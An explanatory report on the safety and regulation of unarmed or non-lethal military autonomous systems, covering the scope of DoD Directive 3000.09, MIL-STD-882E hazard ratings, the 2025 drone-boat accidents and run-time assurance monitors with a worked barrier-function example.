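# Safety, Explainability and Lethality in Military Autonomous Systems That Are Not Lethal Autonomous Weapons

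## Which military systems fall short of a lethal autonomous weapon

Military autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out a task on their own once armed forces have assigned it. Public debate about them has centred on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human intervention. Most military autonomous systems do other work, such as driving supply vehicles, flying unarmed aircraft, reading sensor data or ranking options for commanders. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 briefing for US lawmakers, gives more routine examples, including predicting when equipment will need repair, analysing intelligence, helping planners and matching personnel to jobs.

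Military systems that fall short of a lethal autonomous weapon can still hurt people. A driverless truck can run over a soldier, and a program that ranks targets can put the wrong building at the top of its list. Engineers therefore work on their safety, meaning the likelihood and severity of accidents, and on their explainability, meaning whether the people who depend on an output can get a usable account of it. Lethality is harder to define for an unarmed machine. Here it means the machine's part in deaths caused by an accident or by someone else's weapon. The rules, however, mostly focus on weapons. The principal US policy on military autonomy covers weapon systems and explicitly excludes unarmed platforms, so its scope depends heavily on what counts as a weapon system.

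### From remote control to lethal autonomy

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once activated, performs a task without further human input. A system can be autonomous in some tasks and not others. A drone that holds its height and plans its own route is autonomous in flight, but not in attack if only a pilot can release its bomb. Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quoted a Pentagon official who expected AI to play a growing role but not to appear in every autonomous weapon.

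At one end of the range, people both steer the weapon and choose its target. Most of the small first-person-view drones in the war in Ukraine work this way, with a pilot flying each one by its camera. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, puts the crew for a single strike at three to six people. Besides the pilot, the crew includes someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

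Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend or rank options, but they do not move or fire anything, and a person takes the formal decision. A US example is the Maven Smart System, which is software for intelligence and targeting. According to CSIS, the deputy defence secretary made it a formal acquisition programme in March 2026.

Unarmed platforms that drive, sail or fly themselves also fall short of a lethal autonomous weapon. One example is the US Navy's Sea Hunter, a prototype ship that can cross open ocean for months without a crew. It began trials in 2016 without weapons and was intended to follow submarines. The photo caption in Klare's *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023) included it among the "autonomous weapons systems" under test, but a ship that finds a submarine for someone else to sink does not meet the Pentagon's definition of one.

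A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. One example is the Switchblade 600, an American drone that carries its own warhead and dives onto its target. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security analysis, early versions could keep pursuing a chosen target when the radio link failed, but operators flew them nearly all the way and gave up control only for the final dive.

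It is harder to judge whether a weapon is semi-autonomous when it is sent against a group of targets rather than a single one. The same analysis imagines a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they hunted for individual tanks from the old formation. The analysis also leaves open whether very broad groups, such as any armoured vehicle, are acceptable, but the Pentagon's glossary explicitly says that neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank counts as a specific target group.

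An operator-supervised weapon can select and attack targets without further input while a person watches and can stop it. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, gives the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships as an example of a weapon with several levels of autonomy. In its most automatic setting, Aegis can engage incoming missiles under its crew's supervision. Writers outside the Pentagon often describe this supervisor as "on the loop" and the person who picks targets for a semi-autonomous weapon as "in the loop". The Pentagon's definitions, though, class an operator-supervised weapon as a subtype of autonomous weapon.

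A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack targets, including people, without further human intervention. Real examples are few, and analysts dispute most of them. Israel's Harpy drone has searched for enemy radar emitters and destroyed them since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It targets equipment, but its attacks may also kill the people operating the radar. The V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous, can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande write in a CSIS paper that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but a few pages later they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report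 that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to any operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that.

A weapon's label can depend on the rules for its use as well as its engineering. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones with an operator on the loop, and Just Security reports that they can carry out a whole mission themselves. However, an operator reportedly has to approve each attack, and this rule makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. Whether capability or permitted use should decide the category is a separate question, which matters to the people who build the parts.

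### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a 2012 version. It applies to the design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It uses the term "autonomous weapon system" without "lethal", so it also covers a device that selects its own targets but only jams them.

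Paragraph 1.1.b excludes seven categories from the directive. The two most relevant here are unarmed platforms, whoever or whatever controls them, and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The others are cyber capabilities, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines, and unexploded ordnance. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes that the new statement of purpose refers to "armed platforms", where the old one referred to "manned and unmanned platforms". He takes this as confirmation that the directive does not cover unarmed surveillance drones.

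The directive does not define "weapon system". Its glossary refers readers to the department's military dictionary, which defines the term, roughly, as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient. The term therefore covers equipment that is not itself a weapon, such as the radar of a missile battery.

The Department of Defense directive requires every system within its scope to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Neither the directive nor any other agreed text defines what level is appropriate. Developers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within limits of time and place that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or return to the operator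 for input. Relevant personnel must also be able to explain the technology. Scharre notes that the geographical limit was new in 2023, and that the wording softened from measures that "ensure" weapons function as intended to measures that "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

Some autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve formal development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. If there is an urgent military need, any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review.

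Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons from senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second is operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attack, provided that they fire at materiel (equipment, not people). The third, added in 2023, is operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing at materiel. Scharre observes that this exemption does not require a sudden or massed attack, so the Pentagon could mount something like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. The fourth is autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. None of the exemptions covers a weapon that selects human targets by itself.

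| Type of system | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that a person steers by hand | No | No |
| Decision-support software outside a weapon system | No | No |
| Unarmed platform | No | No |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised weapon | Yes | No for the defensive uses against equipment described above; otherwise yes |
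| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

An exemption removes only the senior review; the design, testing and legal-review rules still apply. The directive does not ban any weapon. On the day it was released, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for it in 2023, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

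### Four systems near the line

Cargo drones are easy to classify. The uncrewed K-MAX helicopter that carried supplies for US Marines in Afghanistan was unarmed, so paragraph 1.1.b would exclude it whether a pilot on the ground or an autopilot flew it. The exclusion would still cover a helicopter carrying artillery shells as freight, but not one that could drop a munition on a target, even if both used the same flight software.

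On a plain reading, the Department of Defense directive also does not cover an unarmed drone that locates targets for artillery. The drone carries no weapon, and Scharre's own example of what the directive omits is a surveillance drone. However, the directive's glossary defines semi-autonomous weapon systems to include those that use autonomy for "acquiring, tracking, and identifying potential targets", so long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The directive therefore covers a camera and recognition software mounted on the gun, but apparently not the same equipment on a separate aircraft that radios coordinates to the gun crew.

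The exclusion for unarmed platforms weakens as the drone is more closely connected to a weapon. Suppose the drone sends coordinates straight to an automatic gun, which fires without anyone approving the target. The drone, data link and gun together select and engage targets without an operator, which is the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The dictionary's wording about related equipment gives a reviewer good grounds to treat the drone as part of that system. The directive contains no test for when two linked machines become one weapon system. That gap probably matters more than the clause on unarmed platforms, because armed forces increasingly buy sensors and weapons separately and connect them with software.

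Software that ranks targets raises the same problem. The directive's glossary counts "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets" among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive covers a ranking program built into a weapon's fire control. If the program instead runs on a server at headquarters, where an officer reads the list and passes an order to a crew, it is most naturally classed as an autonomous or semi-autonomous system that is not a weapon system. The directive does not cover it in that case, even though people may die because of the program's recommendations.

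To close this gap, Bondar and Mande propose in the CSIS paper to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, whether in a munition or running as software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They add that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which is a much broader criterion. The proposed definition covers software that orders a strike by itself but not a program whose list of targets a person approves, which is how the Pentagon describes its current tools. The broader criterion covers that program too, along with much logistics and weather software, since a forecast can also lead to a kill. Just Security more cautiously recommends keeping the definitions and clarifying how they apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, partly because autonomy may come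 to be spread across a network of linked platforms rather than contained in a single weapon.

The last example is an unarmed vehicle that later gets a gun. Such a conversion is plausible, since an Army photograph published by Breaking Defense shows a test stand-in for the planned Robotic Combat Vehicle in a 2021 live-fire exercise. The directive does not cover the vehicle while it is unarmed. Once it has a gun, its classification depends on who selects the targets. If a soldier selects each one from a remote station, the vehicle is at most a semi-autonomous weapon, however well it drives itself, and needs no senior review. If the gun can select targets and fire unaided, both rounds of approval are required unless one of the defensive exemptions applies.

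Paragraph 1.2.c(1) of the Department of Defense directive requires senior review for autonomous weapons that have never had one, including "modifications of an existing non-autonomous weapon system". The wording on modifications fits this case poorly because an unarmed truck was never a weapon system, and paragraph 4.1.b has the same limitation. The truck probably still requires review, because it falls under the first half of paragraph 1.2.c(1) as an autonomous weapon without earlier approval.

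Paragraph 1.2.c(2) of the directive requires a new review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, an addition that Scharre calls particularly consequential. An unarmed vehicle has no such approval, so its perception and driving software can change for years without a review under the directive. If the vehicle is later armed, the senior officials first review it when much of that software is finished. The glossary's definition of "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments, and formal development starts only at a set point in the acquisition process. A unit could therefore mount a gun on the vehicle for an exercise before it needed approval for either formal development or fielding, although the general rules on testing would apply as soon as the vehicle became a weapon system.

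### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(a) orders the "Secretary of War", the administration's title for the defence secretary, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The section sets few requirements for the update's content. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and respects the chain of command, and it must agree with the memorandum's general policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while testing rigorously. The section neither requires nor forbids the Pentagon to move the line between weapons and other systems.

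Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later with six questions. He asked about:

- measures against friendly fire
- whether adversaries might exploit an accident to cost the United States its foreign bases
- how the Pentagon balances speed against enemy manipulation of its systems
- the protection of civilians in host countries
- whether the Pentagon briefs allies on autonomous weapons in their territory
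- who works on preventing and responding to civilian harm

In his first and last questions, Gallego asks about AI decision-support systems as well as weapons. He thus treats a bad targeting recommendation and a malfunctioning weapon as one problem, while the directive he was writing about covers only the weapon. He asked for answers by 26 June. According to NOTUS's news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he was still waiting the week after he wrote, though the deadline had not yet passed.

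The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it also sets out an approval route for weapons that select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to release such a weapon. This limits the weapon's use, but less tightly than having a person approve each target. The text therefore does not support a Pentagon official's statement to NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

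Congress took up the subject the same month. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires: supervision by operators, a way to intervene or stop, fail-safe manual control, monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the systems work as expected, although the Pentagon's budget request that year cut the office's funds by two-thirds. The House committee's version, from 5 June, instructs the Pentagon to update the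 directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves the details to the department.

According to NOTUS, one provision in the Senate draft applies to more than weapons and would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would seem to cover a ranking program at headquarters, even if the directive still did not. The phrase is about as vague in the bill as it is in the directive. Horowitz was not much worried about the rewrite, since he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought the central role of humans in decisions to use force was a good subject for legislation. In the summer of 2026 neither committee's text was law, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would reach final passage.

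No new version of the directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November Hegseth issued guidance meant to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these weapons could already skip senior review under the defensive exemptions. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), dated 2 December, describes the timetable for a new command that will bring the services' drone efforts together, but does not mention a revised directive. That omission is only weak evidence that no revision exists, and the department could have signed an update without releasing it. The January 2023 text is still the latest available, and there is no public sign that its exclusions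 have changed.

### Rules that reach the excluded systems

A system outside Directive 3000.09 is not outside all rules. The Pentagon's five AI ethical principles, which the defence secretary adopted in February 2020, concern the department's "AI capabilities" in general and have no exception for unarmed ones. The directive of the Department of Defense reproduces them. In short, AI should be:

- responsible, with personnel answerable for its development and use
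- equitable, with steps to limit unintended bias
- traceable, so that relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods
- reliable, with testing for explicit and well-defined uses
- governable, so that people can switch off a system that misbehaves

These cover both the spotter drone's recognition software and the ranking program. They might not cover a cargo drone with a conventional autopilot, because it contains no AI.

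The principles are probably still in force, at least on paper. NSPM-11 does not mention them. It rescinds the previous administration's National Security Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance", but the principles are older than that document and came from the defence secretary. They could still change, because NSPM-11 also orders agencies to bring all relevant policies into line with its own. Liang reads a January 2026 order by Hegseth, which requires AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as a sign that the department would reconsider earlier restraints.

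The principles that cover unarmed systems are probably still valid, but very few people are employed to apply them. The best recent evidence that the principles survive is indirect. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, was still measuring the Pentagon against its plan for putting responsible AI into practice, and recommending that it find more staff to do so. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the GAO's findings: 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, the responsible office had filled three of ten authorised posts in February, and its working council had not met between late 2024 and August 2025.

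NSPM-11 may affect such systems more through its other clauses than through the rewrite of the directive. The White House requires all AI in the national security agencies, armed or not, to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Section 3(c) also ordered a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems, again within 90 days.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, covers more than weapon systems. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A cargo drone is hardly a means of warfare in that sense. Software that influences which targets an army attacks, and how fast, is much more likely to count as one, or as part of a new method, though lawyers disagree about it. States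 carry out these reviews themselves and need not publish them. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policies. The Department of Defense directive requires them when the military acquires or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, a narrower category than the one in Article 36.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts systems by purpose. Article 2(3) excludes AI marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act doesn't cover the cargo drone, the spotter, the ranking program or the armed vehicle. It still covers the civilian uses of a navigation package sold to both armies and haulage firms. The Act therefore gives a soldier beside a driverless military truck no more protection than Directive 3000.09 does. The most useful rule for that soldier is an older one, Military Standard 882E,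 the Pentagon's standard for system safety, which covers all kinds of military equipment, armed or unarmed.

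## Safety: how unarmed autonomy causes harm and how that risk is controlled

Military Standard 882E applies to a driverless truck mainly through the contract to build it. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the standard for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, but its application to unarmed equipment depends on general acquisition rules and on what the buyer writes into the contract. If the contract cites the standard without listing specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements bind the manufacturer. The buyer has to order each detailed hazard analysis separately.

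The Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012) defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. An accident, or "mishap", is an unplanned event that causes such harm. The department's current edition, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is a change notice to the 2012 text. The definitions and categories below come from the 2012 text.

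Safety in this sense differs from reliability, which is how consistently a machine does what its designers specified. A truck that always drives through villages at the 80 km/h in its specification is reliable but very dangerous. An unreliable truck can also be harmless, for example if it never starts and so stays in the depot.

Security is protection against people who interfere on purpose. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, worries that a cyberattack could corrupt a weapon's algorithms and make it malfunction, or that an enemy could reprogram it to attack its own side. Whether a fault or an intruder set a machine moving may not matter to the person in front of it, but it matters to engineers because they can try to estimate how often random faults occur, whereas an intruder chooses the most harmful moment to act.

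Mission success is also distinct from safety, and the two can conflict. A supply truck that stops at every shadow will rarely run anyone over, but it will deliver few supplies. The standard allows for this conflict by calling for acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost".

### How the standard rates a hazard

Engineers start by listing hazards and giving each one a severity category. A Catastrophic hazard could kill someone, disable them totally and permanently, do major irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A Critical hazard could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. A Marginal hazard could make someone miss a day's work, and a Negligible hazard would do less harm than that. The rating depends on what could happen, so a near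 miss that might have killed someone is still rated Catastrophic.

The next rating is probability, on a scale from Frequent to Improbable. Improbable generally means a chance of less than one in a million. Each level has one description for a single item and another for a fleet. For example, a Remote accident is unlikely in the life of one truck, but an army can reasonably expect one across its whole fleet. Another level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Training and warnings cannot move a hazard to that level.

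Severity and probability together give the risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone therefore never drops below Medium risk unless engineers eliminate it. The standard ranks the ways of reducing a risk from most to least effective: designing the hazard out, changing the design to make the accident rarer or milder, adding a protective device, adding a warning, and relying on signs, procedures, training and protective clothing. Programmes should avoid depending on the last group alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards.

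A designated official has to accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it, and a user representative has to agree if the risk is Serious or High. The standard allows a High risk that has been accepted in this way.

The Department of Defense treats software separately because it considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. Engineers can measure how quickly brake pads wear out by observing thousands of them, but software doesn't wear out. It fails whenever its inputs trigger a flaw that was there from the start. In a fault tree, which traces an accident back to its possible causes, safety engineers therefore often assume that the software will fail unless analysis supports a lower probability.

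Instead of probability, the standard uses five software control categories, which describe how much authority a program has and what could stop it:

1. Autonomous: the software controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can detect a fault and intervene safely in time.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. Displays that require an operator's immediate action also belong here.
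3. Redundant fault tolerant: another controller must complete the command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition.
4. Influential: the software informs an operator's decisions, but no accident follows if the operator does nothing.
5. No safety impact.

"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. A self-driving truck could fall into category 2 if a separate braking system can intervene when the truck makes an error.

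The category and the severity together determine how much checking the software needs. For a Catastrophic hazard, autonomous and semi-autonomous software get the strictest checks, which are in-depth safety testing and analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code. Redundant fault-tolerant software needs the same checks except the code analysis. Influential software, which would include many decision-support systems, needs the same testing, but analysis of only its requirements and architecture. If a programme skips the strictest checks, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and the programme manager decides whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

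### A driverless truck in a convoy

Suppose a soldier drives the lead truck in a supply convoy and five driverless trucks follow. During a halt, a mechanic walks in front of the third truck to look at a tyre. The lead truck pulls away and the third truck follows.

The hazard is Catastrophic because it could kill the mechanic. If the safety team judges that such an accident is likely at some time in the truck's life, the probability is Occasional and the risk is High. The team could design out much of the hazard by requiring a person to release each truck after a halt. That takes time and puts people on foot beside the road, where the army least wants them. A less disruptive measure is a short-range sensor that holds the brakes while anything is close to the bumper. A horn would help a little, and an order to stay clear of the bumpers would help least, particularly with tired people at night.

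If the sensor lowers the probability to Remote, the risk becomes Serious, and at Improbable it becomes Medium. The team needs evidence for either reduction. The sensor does not change the severity or reduce the checking that the driving software needs. It may move that software from category 1 to category 2, but both categories require the same amount of work when a death is possible.

*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that MIL-STD-882E offers little on specific mitigation strategies for each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. That suits a truck well, although ISO 26262 is designed for ordinary traffic and does not account for ambushes. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, challenges the risk matrix itself. Its method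 identifies which commands would be unsafe in which circumstances, then uses the effectiveness of the safeguards as a proxy for probability. For the mechanic, the unsafe command is "follow the leader" given while someone is in the way, and a team can identify that without inventing a number for how often it will happen.

### When stopping is dangerous

A fail-stop machine shuts down or stops moving when it detects a fault. This works well for a factory robot, and usually for a civilian driverless car that can pull over and wait. A fail-operational machine keeps working after a fault, perhaps with reduced performance. Aircraft need at least some fail-operational parts because they cannot stop in mid-air.

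Stopping may be the worst thing an autonomous military truck can do. A truck that halts on a mountain road because it has lost the leader's signal blocks everyone behind it, possibly where an enemy is waiting. An enemy can also cause the halt by leaving a cardboard box on the road, if the trucks stop for any unfamiliar object, or by jamming the radio link, if they stop when it fails.

MIL-STD-882E handles this badly because it counts only unintentional harm. The enemy intends the deaths in an ambush, so a halt that exposes the convoy to attack is arguably not a mishap. A team that only minimised mishap risk would therefore make the convoy stop too often. The phrase about operational effectiveness allows the team to correct for this, but the risk matrix does not include operational effectiveness.

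A truck that keeps driving after a camera fails may run over the soldiers it was meant to supply, or an uninvolved civilian. Fail-operational design, which lets a vehicle keep working after a fault, is also expensive. A disagreement between two computers shows that something is wrong but not which one is wrong, so designers often need a third, along with spare power, steering and brakes. The practical compromise is often a reduced mode, in which the truck drives slowly along a route already known to be clear until it reaches an agreed rallying point. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes run-time monitoring as a way for a system to degrade gracefully instead of failing.

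The right response to a fault depends on where the truck is, which is a reason to let commanders change it. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) list the ability to adjust a system's degree of autonomy as one of 13 matters to settle before handing decisions to a machine. A commander could order trucks to stop for any fault inside the base and to keep moving outside it. But each extra mode is another setting that somebody can get wrong.

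### The 2025 drone-boat accidents

A wrong setting nearly killed a man in June 2025 during trials of small uncrewed boats. The most detailed account is Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The boats, Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) made by BlackSea Technologies, were at a harbour in southern California to test competing autonomy software from L3Harris and Anduril. The tests were for Replicator, the Pentagon's programme to field thousands of drones by August 2025.

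Support boats were towing the GARCs out to sea, with the GARCs' engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off. Someone on the dock accidentally sent one GARC a message that unlocked its autonomy mode. Its L3Harris software was instructed to stay 80 metres from every other object, but the GARC was still tied to its towboat. It sped off on its tether, swerved back and forth across the towboat's bow and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The GARC then turned and came back towards him at speed, for reasons that investigators apparently never established. The captain of another towboat put his own vessel in the way while a third crew pulled the man out. The episode lasted about three minutes, and he escaped serious injury.

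The towboat captain could not take control of the GARC, so for him its software fell in the standard's category 1, regardless of what the designers had intended. The severity was Catastrophic because he could easily have drowned or been run down.

The second accident came in July, during another Navy test off California. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that one drone boat stalled and another hit it while officials were trying to fix the software. One was a BlackSea boat and the other a Corsair, made by its rival Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat coming in fast from starboard, hitting a wave, riding up over the other boat's deck and dropping back into the sea. The stalled boat became an obstacle because it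 stopped, as a fail-stop machine does. Both boats were uncrewed, but a crewed boat could have been in the same spot.

Accounts of the causes differ in emphasis. The investigation that Manson describes blamed the June accident on the operator's slip, and L3Harris added that the operator was not its employee. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents combined human error with software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the outside autonomy software. The Reuters account seems more useful, because people often send wrong messages, and a design that lets one wrong message unlock a boat under tow is itself a hazard.

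The repairs support the same conclusion. The programme added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. The standard ranks these measures, a protective device and a warning, above telling operators to be careful. According to Isegoria's excerpt, rival companies were also to start sharing safety lessons.

Dawn reported that after the accidents, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million. The Navy's office for buying drone boats came under review after a series of setbacks. It had already lost its admiral, but because of a complaint about him rather than the accidents.

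In mid-2025, Replicator's managers were still not comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. But by July 2026, the US military had used three Corsairs to strike a naval maintenance site at Bandar Abbas in Iran, and the Navy had taken a GARC, the other type of vessel in the collision a year earlier, into its first live-fire exercise, according to Defense News' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026).

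### Aircraft lost in 2026

Arthur (2026), in *Japanese Global Hawk drone splashes down in crash*, reports that a Japanese Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone that flies its routes mostly by itself, nosedived into the Sea of Japan in September 2026. The crash cut Japan's Global Hawk fleet by a third. News reports from the week of a crash cannot establish its cause, so the loss is weak evidence about autonomy. But an unarmed aircraft of that size could still kill people if it fell on a ship or a town.

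On 6 April a YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed fighter built by General Atomics for the US Air Force, crashed in the California desert just after take-off. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the autopilot was a new high-performance design. The aircraft is meant for combat, but the error had nothing to do with choosing or attacking a target, and a cargo drone with the same fault could have crashed in the same way.

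The company changed the software, and the aircraft was flying again by late May. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response vindicated its policy of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". Accepting test risk is reasonable over an empty desert, but the June boat accident also happened during a test, and the person at risk was a man in a towboat.

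### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance limits what a complicated controller can do, so that safety does not depend on fully understanding it. The main controller may be a neural network or any other program too complex to check fully. A backup controller, simple enough to check thoroughly, performs a basic action such as braking in a straight line. A monitor switches control between the two.

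The monitor works with a safe set, which contains the positions, speeds and other conditions from which the backup can still prevent an accident. A truck five metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 20 metres per second is outside this set, even though it has not crashed yet, because the backup can no longer prevent the crash.

Many times a second, the system goes through the same cycle:

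1. The main controller proposes a command, such as a speed and a steering angle.
2. The monitor reads the vehicle's current state from its sensors.
3. It predicts where the command would take the vehicle by the next check.
4. If the vehicle would still be in the safe set, the command goes through.
5. If not, the backup takes over, or the monitor replaces the command with the nearest safe one.
6. The main controller gets control back once the vehicle is well inside the safe set, with some margin to stop the two from swapping back and forth.

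The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The "main controller" in this case is the human pilot. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, several of whom had passed out. The method suits this problem because the aircraft can usually escape simply by climbing.

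One common way to write the monitor's rule is a control barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here h measures how far the system is from danger. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside, and dh/dt is its rate of change over time. The positive constant α, in units of "per second", sets how quickly the system may use up its remaining margin. Far from the edge, h is large and the machine may approach quickly. At the edge, dh/dt may not be negative, so the machine may not go any further. If the condition always holds, h never falls faster than an exponential decay and never drops below zero.

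Suppose a driverless truck is 60 metres behind a broken-down vehicle and must stay at least 10 metres away. If h is the distance minus 10, h starts at 50 metres. The broken-down vehicle is stationary, so dh/dt is −v, where v is the truck's speed. With α at 0.2 per second, the condition becomes −v ≥ −0.2 × 50, or v ≤ 10 metres per second (36 km/h). If the main controller commands 14 metres per second, the monitor limits the truck to 10. At a distance of 35 metres, h is 25 and the limit is 5 metres per second. At 15 metres, the limit is 1 metre per second.

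The limit protects people only if the truck can brake hard enough to follow it. A truck that follows this limit has to slow at α times its speed, which is 2 metres per second squared at the start, and a loaded truck can do that on a decent road. With α at 1, the monitor would permit 50 metres per second at the same distance and then require braking at about five times the acceleration due to gravity. Designers therefore often build the stopping distance into h, and have to allow for mud, ice and overloading.

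They also have to decide what happens outside the safe set, as the June boat accident illustrates. The 80-metre rule can be treated as a barrier, with h equal to the distance from the towboat minus 80. If the tow line was 20 metres long, h was −60 when the autonomy came on. With α at 0.2, the condition then requires the boat to move away at at least 12 metres per second (about 23 knots) while tied to the towboat, which had a man in it. Whether or not L3Harris's software contained a barrier function, any rule that treats closeness as an emergency and ignores the rope will tend to drive the boat away from the towboat. That would explain the first lurch, but not why the boat later came back. A better monitor would have prevented the autonomy software from taking control while the boat was outside its safe set.

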